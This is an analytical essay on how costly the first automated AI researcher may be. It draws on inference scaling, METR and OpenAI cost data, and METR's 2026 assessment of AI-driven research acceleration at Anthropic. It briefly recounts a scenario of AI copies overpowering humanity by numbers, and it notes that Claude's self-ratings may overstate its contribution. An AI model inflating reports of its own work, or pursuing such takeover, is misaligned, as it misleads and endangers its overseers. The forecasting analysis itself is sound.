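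Suppose the best model today could do a researcher's whole job with 10,000 times the usual inference, and that better training cuts the requirement tenfold each year. A company that can afford that much inference gets an automated researcher now, while one that can afford only 100 times the usual amount waits two years. The first automated researcher therefore comes from the company that spends the most, and it arrives when that company's budget is only just enough, because if less had been enough, the company would have succeeded earlier.

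OpenAI's o3 was a small-scale example. In December 2024 it scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid worker scored 75%, according to *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At the highest setting, a single puzzle cost about $3,000. Ord believes a person would solve one for less than $5, which would make o3 more than 600 times as expensive. On one puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes, o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

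The selection argument depends on models improving smoothly. If a company can afford 1,000 times the usual inference, and its next model needs only 10 times, its first automated researcher will cost far less than it was willing to pay. This is more likely if there are big jumps between models, or if the company keeps its chips for training and tests the new model only briefly.

Another reader of *counting agis* accepted that the first system would use enormous amounts of compute, but expected this to last only hours or days. He argued that a system using many orders of magnitude more computation than a brain must have easy savings available, and that it could find them itself. A third reader replied that the field already has researchers as good as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and their work doesn't produce such jumps within days. One more such researcher, in this reader's view,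 might speed up a company by a factor of 1.2. This reply is strongest in the bottom row of the table, where the system adds 120 researchers to a staff of thousands. A quick fall in costs is much easier to imagine with 200,000 researchers looking for savings.

### Plateaus

If inference scaling stops working before it reaches human level, no amount of spending on inference will produce an automated researcher, and the developer has to train a better model. The writer Gwern Branwen made this objection in a comment on *Scaling inference*. He wrote that search at inference time improves the score immediately but "asymptotes hard". His example is chess. A grandmaster considers only a handful of positions a second, and computers surpassed that long ago. If searching more positions were enough, they would have beaten grandmasters in the 1960s. Beyond a certain point, the program needs better judgment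 about which positions to search.

An imperfect check on the answers makes the plateau worse. Another comment on the post quotes research on coding tasks in which performance peaked after about ten attempts and then declined because the checker was slightly unreliable, and each further attempt gave a wrong answer another chance to pass. AI research has few automatic checks, so it will probably reach this limit sooner than mathematics.

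The plateaus move as newer models learn to make use of more compute. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and Ord points out that companies are working on ways to use still more. The Navier–Stokes agents are a later example, though again from mathematics.

A plateau would weaken both sides of the argument. It would delay the first automated researcher until someone trained a better model, which would then need less extra inference. It would also limit how costly the first system could be. If research gains level off after spending rises by two or three orders of magnitude, a developer has no reason to spend 10,000 times the usual amount, and the bottom row of the table would no longer apply.

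### Spending the inference during training

Gwern's larger objection is that companies don't have to make users pay for the extra thinking. A developer can let a reasoning model work on hard problems at great expense, keep the successful attempts, cut out the dead ends, and train the next model on what remains. That model reaches the answer with much less thinking. On this view, the main purpose of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. If a system costs 1,000 times too much to run, the company can keep it private and continue training until the cost is 100 times too much, then 10 times, then no longer too high.

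The clearest precedent is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. It alternated between amplification, which makes a model stronger by spending more computation on each move, and distillation, which trains the model to produce the stronger moves without the extra computation.

1. The starting point is a neural network, M0, that looks at a position and immediately gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first it knows nothing about Go, and its outputs are random.
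2. To amplify M0, the program adds a search. Before each move it calls M0 thousands of times to explore how the game might continue. M0 plus search chooses better moves than M0 alone, at thousands of times the cost.
3. The amplified program plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. To distil the result, DeepMind's system trains the network further, so that its instant probabilities come closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates of the winner come closer to what happened in the games. The new network, M1, is weaker than M0 with search but better than M0 alone, and costs no more to run than M0 did.
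5. The program adds search to M1, which produces better games than before, and distils those into M2.

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in all, or about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours it was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it could beat that version 100 games to 0. After 40 days it stopped improving. Its rating with search was then 5,185 on the Elo scale, which chess and Go players use, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

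These results partly support both sides. The training rounds produced a network that could play like a professional without search, so distillation did turn skill that needed a lot of computation into skill that needed little. But the version with search had passed the best humans by the 36-hour mark, while the network alone still had not passed them after 40 days. Amplification came first even in the best known case of distillation. A company that used this method on an automated AI researcher would probably have an expensive version before it had a cheap one, if only for as long as a round or two of training takes, though outsiders might see only the cheap version.

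For language models, the equivalent would be to let a model reason at enormous length, train a new model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat. Each game of Go ends with a clear winner, which gives the system a signal to learn from. Mathematics and programming provide a similar signal, but judgments about which research question to pursue don't. The process might also stall after one round instead of a thousand, or need a larger model each time, which would raise the running cost again. Ord gave the literal version perhaps a 10% chance of working, though he thought it substantially more likely that something similar would. In his GovAI report, he adds that no company had yet been seen to use the method successfully on language models, and that this "should give pause".

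### Does reasoning in text make for a slower takeoff?

Reasoning models have led some writers on AI safety to expect that new abilities will be slow and expensive at first. If ability grows with the logarithm of inference compute, each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A company could then preview its next model by giving its current one a hundred times the compute, and people would have some time to get used to a new ability before it became cheap.

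*Scaling inference* applies this to a 2022 scenario from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. He argued that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year each, enough to overpower humanity by numbers alone. The scenario is much less plausible if every task costs $3,000, as tasks did at o3's hardest settings. *Scaling inference* predicts that the first such systems will cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed.

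The preview has limits. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, could not have solved competition mathematics however long it reasoned, so some abilities need a better model and could arrive with it all at once. A model that reasons expensively might also discover a cheaper kind of AI, such as the one Byrnes expects. The argument also depends on models reasoning in text. Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, lets a model reason in its internal numbers without writing words, and a model that could do a lot of work per token would avoid much of the cost.

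Inference scaling makes takeoff slower by making it start earlier. It may not change the date at which automated researchers become cheap.

### What the labs did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have used both routes, often for the same model. For training, Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to train o3. xAI reportedly spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, in July 2025, as on pre-training. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still attributed recent progress in mathematics and coding to models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method uses inference during training, but without AlphaGo Zero's full series of successive improvements.

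Existing AI abilities have become much cheaper. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the small version, o3-mini, would beat o1 on many coding tasks at a massive saving. OpenAI had first shown o1 only three months earlier. But the same announcement also featured puzzles that cost $3,000 each to solve.

One reason to expect a slow, costly first system is that reinforcement learning largely teaches models to make good use of longer thinking. Ord examined the first reasoning models and found that most of their improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, and much less from better answers at a fixed length. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improved performance only as much as a threefold increase in inference. This was good value while reinforcement learning was a tiny share of the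 training budget, but by October 2025 it no longer was, and he expected companies to rely more on inference from then on.

Companies have continued to spend heavily on inference when they want a result that no model has produced before. OpenAI had a new, stronger model for Navier–Stokes and still ran thousands of copies of it for days. If it builds its first automated AI researcher in the same way, each task will cost far more than it does with the company's everyday agents. An increase of 100 times seems a better guess than 10,000 times, given how much work OpenAI got from the Navier–Stokes tokens. At 100 times the cost, 6% of OpenAI's 2025 chips could run 12,000 automated researchers, slightly more than the number of human researchers at all the frontier AI companies combined at the time.

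## What AI agents cost compared with human researchers

As AI agents take on longer tasks, their cost could grow faster than the human wages they save. The first system that can do a researcher's whole job would then probably be very expensive. If agents instead stay cheap as their tasks get longer, that system might be cheap from the start.

Two analyses of METR's data reached opposite conclusions about how the cost of AI agents compares with that of human researchers. The more convincing one found that, on tasks lasting minutes to hours, the computation costs about 3% of what a person would. But that figure leaves out most of the cost of failed attempts, human checking and experiments, and those costs can be much larger than the price of the tokens.

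### Ord's hourly rate

In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord wrote that over seven years the best models had grown about 4,000 times larger and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000 times. Efficiency had also improved enormously, so nobody knew whether agents were becoming more or less expensive relative to people. If time horizons and costs both triple every year, an agent's cost stays the same fraction of a human's. If costs grow faster than that, METR's record becomes closer to a measure of what agents can do at any price.

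Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. Task length is measured by how long a human would take, so an agent that costs $20 to run on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10.

Ord used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with its budget, because METR's total spending is sometimes many times more than necessary. METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it keeps an agent running after extra tokens have stopped helping. The chart's line for people is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves climb quickly and then flatten.

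Ord marked two points on each curve. The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon before this point and less than doubles it afterward. The "saturation point" comes later, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that the 1% threshold is arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves flatten.

At their sweet spots, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. The agents were much more expensive closer to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so making its horizon less than three times as long meant raising its budget per task from about $10 to $240. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, or about $525 for a task it had a 50%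 chance of failing.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He noted that his sample was small and that the prices for OpenAI's models looked suspicious. METR had estimated those prices from the price of o1, an older model, and they may have been several times too high. The upward trend depends largely on two of those models, o3 and GPT-5.

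### Cost per completed task

A 2026 reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs instead of the budget curves. For each model, it included only tasks that the model had completed and that took people between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's 50% horizon. The median ratio of a run's inference cost to the human cost of the same task was roughly 3% for current frontier models. This ratio had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

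The reply also estimated how quickly horizons would have grown if companies had refused to spend more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. For a task of a given length:

chance of affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

The affordable horizon is the length of the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. Since 2024 it has doubled about every three months, whether cost is capped at a quarter of the human cost, capped at 1/32 of it, or not capped.

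The cap shortens the horizon, but the growth rate stays the same. A cap of one thirty-second is about 3%, the same as the median cost ratio, so it rules out roughly half of the successes near a typical model's full horizon. But if horizons double every three months, even a cap that halved the horizon would set a company back by only three months.

Newer prices also suggest that agents can improve without costing much more. Amplifying, a website with price data on coding tools, lists the average cost per task on a coding index in June 2026. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 53.6 at $2.09 a task, and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 60.4 at $2.21, a gain of about seven points for 12 cents more. Raising GPT-5.5 to its highest effort brought the score to 65.3 but nearly doubled the cost, to $4.33.

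That comparison covers only two models from one company. Over a longer period, Mertens and Thompson (2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

### One GPT-5 task at three prices

The two methods give different results for GPT-5. The table uses a human wage of $120 an hour, and its first two rows assume a 1.5-hour task, the midpoint of the one-to-two-hour range in the reply.

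| What counts as the cost | Amount | Per human hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median successful run on tasks of one to two hours | $1.29 | $0.86 | 0.7% |
| Budget needed for a horizon in that range, from the reply's data | just over $10 | about $7 | 6% |
| Budget needed for a two-hour horizon, from Ord's chart | $240 | $120 | 100% |

To draw a budget curve, METR applies the same spending limit to every task and counts any run that reaches the limit unfinished as a failure. Raising GPT-5's limit above $10 makes little difference on tasks that take people an hour or two, because it mostly finishes those for much less. But the higher limit lets GPT-5 complete a few more tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours, which shifts the fitted curve and raises the 50% horizon. Ord then divides the new limit by the new horizon, in effect pricing a two-hour task as if it were a much longer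 one. By the reply's calculation, this overstates the median hourly cost by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, the trend across them isn't reliable either.

The even larger gap between the second and third rows probably has other causes. One is METR's guess at GPT-5's price. Another is that METR later revised GPT-5's horizon upwards, to about three and a half hours, so on the new curve a two-hour task is no longer close to GPT-5's limit, where tasks are expensive.

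For a typical task near a model's horizon, the reply's method is clearly better because it counts what each run cost. But it counts only successful runs. At a 50% success rate, including failed runs raises 3% to 6% if they cost as much as successful ones, and to 33% if they cost ten times as much. Including them did raise the median for o1 and o3, which spend heavily on tasks they fail, but it made little difference for most other models. Counting only successful runs also favors tasks that are cheap for their length, because models tend to succeed on those. And a company pays the mean cost, which a few very long runs can pull well above the median.

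The prices probably err in the other direction. METR's records give only a total token count for each run, so the reply assumed that the agent read half the tokens and wrote the other half, which cost more. In Amplifying's data, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort used an average of 4.8 million tokens in nine minutes, or nearly 9,000 a second. No model writes that fast for one user, so the agent must have read almost all of those tokens. If METR's runs had a similar mix, the reply's cost estimates are too high.

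The 3% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But it would have to be 30 times too low for agents to cost as much as people on these tasks, and nothing in the dispute suggests an error that large.

Ord's figures are still relevant to the hardest tasks. A company that uses agents as assistants can avoid giving them tasks that would be too expensive, but a system that does the whole job has to do those tasks too. Even according to the reply, the first AIs with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labour, because companies can pay extra to get an ability sooner, but cheap ones will probably follow shortly afterwards.

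### Retries and checking

The price of a run also leaves out the person who has to find out whether it worked. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds on half of its attempts at a 90-minute task, spends $1.29 on each, and an engineer paid $120 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each result. If each attempt is independent of the last, then

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) ÷ chance of success = ($1.29 + $30) ÷ 0.5 ≈ $63

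The $63 is 35% of the $180 that the engineer would cost for the whole task. Tokens account for only 4% of the $63, so the company would save little even if OpenAI gave them away.

Attempts often aren't independent. A 50% success rate could mean that GPT-5 always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, so retrying would be useless. The engineer would then check one attempt at each task and do the failed tasks herself. The average cost per task would be $1.29 + $30 + half of $180, or about $121, two-thirds of the human cost.

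Mistakes that checking misses add further costs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer could check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

On long tasks, retries could become the main cost. Ord argued in 2025 that an agent's chance of success decays like a radioactive substance. If it has a 50% chance on a task of one "half-life", it has a 25% chance on a task twice as long and about 6% on one four times as long. A simple cost model follows from this. For a task of length t and an agent with half-life h,

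cost ratio = (agent's cost per hour of task ÷ human hourly wage) × 2^(t/h)

The last factor is the average number of attempts needed. If an agent costs $17.60 per hour of task, a human earns $150 per hour and the agent's half-life is five hours, an eight-hour task costs 36% as much with the agent as with the human. The agent stops being cheaper at about 15 hours, and a 40-hour task costs 30 times as much with the agent. Reliability matters much more than price here. Raising the half-life from one hour to five reduces the attempts needed for an eight-hour task from 256 to about three.

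The model's predictions for long projects are alarming, but they depend on a curve that nobody has tested at that length. METR fits a different curve, on which success falls more slowly as tasks become very long. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a cost of 3% per attempt. The calculation for METR's type of curve uses an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

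| Length of task | Attempts, if success decays with a half-life | Cost ratio | Attempts, on METR's kind of curve | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.2 | 4% | 1.3 | 4% |
| 12 hours | 2 | 6% | 2 | 6% |
| 40 hours | 10 | 30% | 4.3 | 13% |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 10,000 | 310 | 14 | 43% |

The two cost curves are almost the same for tasks of up to 12 hours, so measurements on short tasks can't show which is right. For a month's work they differ by a factor of about 700, and depending on the curve, an agent costs either less than half as much as a person or far more.

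Splitting the work avoids much of the problem. If someone can divide the month of work into 40 four-hour tasks, the agent needs about 50 attempts, and the tokens cost about 4% of the human price even on the half-life curve. Half an hour of human checking per attempt adds 25 hours, which brings the total to about 20% of the human price. However, an automated AI researcher would have to divide the work and check the pieces itself, which takes judgment, and some research questions don't divide into pieces that anyone can check separately.

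### When a person becomes better value

The experiments that agents run also cost money. METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes this cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR compared AI agents with human researchers on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors gave answers implying that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. METR then had agents try to improve on the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds.

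The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR retested their final versions. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Still, $3,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of about 1.2%, so even at the top of the range, the agent matched people only until about one second had been taken off the record, and people did better beyond that.

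If an agent beats a human with $1,000, a company can't get ten times the progress just by running it ten times. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. The agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a second agent of the same kind finds the same branches bare, while people can reach higher. Even an agent that succeeds every time can run out of things to contribute, so this is a different problem from unreliability.

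Experiments made up around 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by about 30% at most. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because the agents had constant access to four powerful servers and probably ran too many experiments. It expects a better setup would cost considerably less, but would not much increase the largest improvement the agents could find. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents because the human estimate covers only labour.

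An expenditure horizon is finite only while agents run out of improvements faster than people do. Once they don't, the agent's curve never falls below the human one and the horizon becomes unlimited. METR writes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as the automation of AI research under many definitions. The first automated AI researcher could therefore show up as a jump in the horizon from some thousands of dollars to no limit.

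### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI's figures for its own agent use cover real research, including failed attempts. In mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of agent inference a day, at the API prices that outside developers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI reported in November that the median had reached $2,400 by October. This fourfold rise in about two months is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

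At list price, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is twice the $1,200 a day for an engineer at METR's rate of $150 an hour, and 60% of the $4,000 a day for a researcher paid $1 million a year. OpenAI pays less than list price, which has to cover more than the cost of running the chips. But if OpenAI could otherwise have sold that computing power to customers, the list price is closer to the agents' real cost.

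If agents really could replace human work at 3% of its cost, spending $2,400 a day per researcher would buy each researcher the output of about 80 engineers paid $120 an hour. OpenAI's staff value their agents at far less than that. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten would lose four people so that the other six could have agents, which makes the agents worth about two-thirds of a colleague to each of the six.

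At $1 million a year each, the four people cost $16,000 a day, while agents for the remaining six cost $14,400 a day at list prices. So the agents are worth roughly what they cost, if 40% is the most that the team would give up. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and one researcher couldn't make good use of 80 human engineers either. But the difference between 80 engineers and two-thirds of a colleague is far too large to be explained by flaws in the survey. Much of what the agents produce must be work that fails, that nobody has time to check, or that nobody would have paid a person to do.

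An hour of running time also costs much more than the Navier–Stokes agents' $7, which excludes the cost of what they read. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing the median bill by that running time gives about $53 an hour, which is probably too low because a few heavy users will have pushed the average bill above the median. Outside OpenAI, The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer, Peter Steinberger, who ran about 100 coding agents for $13,000 each in a month. If they ran continuously, each cost $18 an hour.

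At these prices, an agent costs less per hour than an engineer. But the bills don't show how much human work an agent completes in an hour, and they exclude the wages of the people who direct the agents and step in when they get stuck.

### From a few hours' work to a whole job

The tasks in METR's data have a clear goal and end point. A researcher also has to decide what to work on, and may not find out for months that the choice was a bad one. A cost per task can't include the cost of these decisions, because someone makes them before the task begins. OpenAI's bills don't include it either, since its staff still decide which ideas to pursue.

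Agents cost little on short tasks, but the rest of a researcher's job could be much more expensive. At 3% of an engineer's $120 an hour, an agent costs $3.60 for each hour of human work. If the whole job took 10 times as much inference per hour of work, an automated AI researcher would cost $36 an hour, and at 100 times it would cost $360. A human researcher on $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour. On these numbers, the AI would cost more than the human only if it needed about 140 times the inference that agents now use on tasks lasting a few hours.

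The multiple will certainly be more than one, because the system's cost would include its failed attempts and the checking that engineers do now. On the 90-minute GPT-5 task, one failure per success and 15 minutes of human checking per attempt raised the cost from $1.29 to $63, a factor of about 50. An AI might check its own work for much less than an engineer's wage, but it would also have to choose the research questions. A multiple of 100 is therefore plausible. At that multiple, the first automated AI researcher would be about three times as expensive as an ordinary engineer but slightly cheaper than the researchers it was built to replace.

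## How well today's AI agents do AI research

AI agents can already do a good part of an AI researcher's work, though their research judgment is still weak. OpenAI's agents finish almost half of the medium-sized tasks that its researchers give them. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Research could therefore speed up a great deal before any system can do the whole job.

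### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on the tasks its researchers actually give them, which is more realistic than a benchmark. It groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

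The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. This gap makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, perhaps because they learned which tasks the agents do well. If every request succeeded at one of these two rates, switching 39% of requests from serving code to monitoring would raise the average from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large switch in seven months seems unlikely, though, and the models also got better, so at least part of the rise is probably real.

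Other signs suggest that agents are taking over routine work. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were posting fewer questions in one of its main technical help channels, and that one support team had stopped holding office hours. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though the company also had more computing power.

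The agents' judgment is weaker. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers criticised it in interviews and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### The work that Claude leads at Anthropic

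Anthropic estimates that its own model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

The two companies' percentages measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by how long each task would take a person. Some of Anthropic's ratings come from Claude, which may overstate its own contribution.

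Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, people would still need 74% of their former time for the rest, so the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. Any larger speedup has to come from Claude's help with tasks that people lead, or from people shifting towards work that Claude does well.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation is based on only a few months of data, and the first tasks Claude took over were probably the easiest to hand over.

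### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's overall research and development, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

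METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

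Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

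Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted this evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about the result.

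METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

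METR's judgment deserves some weight partly because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had not expected much either. He had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public scores alone justify believing in some acceleration, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends on trusting METR.

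### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other resources.

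Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the findings show Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, because progress has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main reason. Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The two positions are closer than they sound. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models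 of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. On Cotra's reading, AI only has to be a plausible explanation for the doubling, and her conclusion then follows from METR's central estimate.

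### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra goes on to argue that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation starts from the two sources of better models:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much more each chip can do with better algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms each used to add one unit of progress per year. To double the total to four while chips still add one, algorithms must add three, which is triple their earlier rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the original progress, algorithmic progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.

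Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

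Small changes in the measured pace change this result a lot. The table shows the result for several of METR's figures, assuming that chips and algorithms contributed equally in the past and leaving out the allowance for harder ideas.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
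| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's benchmark scores) | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 3 times (high end of METR's range) | 5 times | 25 times |

OpenAI's survey suggests a figure near the top of the table. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents. By Cotra's formula, those answers imply that the agents multiply labour by about 1.7 and 1.4. The survey covers a different company, but both figures are far below tenfold. If AI made each member of a ten-person team ten times as fast, the team could lose nine people and still produce as much as it would without AI.

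Self-reports are generally poor evidence of how much AI improves productivity. In an AI usage survey METR (2026) published in May, the median reported increase in the value of respondents' work was 1.4 to 2 times, even though they thought they worked three times as fast. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought even a fourfold productivity gain was very unlikely at the time.

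Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. That extrapolation starts from the tenfold figure, the least certain number in her argument.

### Eight times as much code

Code output is a more direct measure of labour. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) worked out what the increase might mean for research, but some of his METR colleagues dispute his analysis.

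Thomas Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that AI helps only with the code. In the simplest model,

research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If extra code is a poor substitute for that work, researchers will use the time they save for it instead. Suppose AI made coding 23 times as fast and people cut their coding from half of their time to 17%. They would still produce about eight times as much code and have 1.65 times as long for everything else. In this version of the model, research output rises by a factor of 2.7, almost the same as before.

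The weak point is the measure of code, because AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code and a gain in research of about 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that only 2.5 times as much real code might remain after both corrections, which would reduce the gain to 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of the gain was about 2.5.

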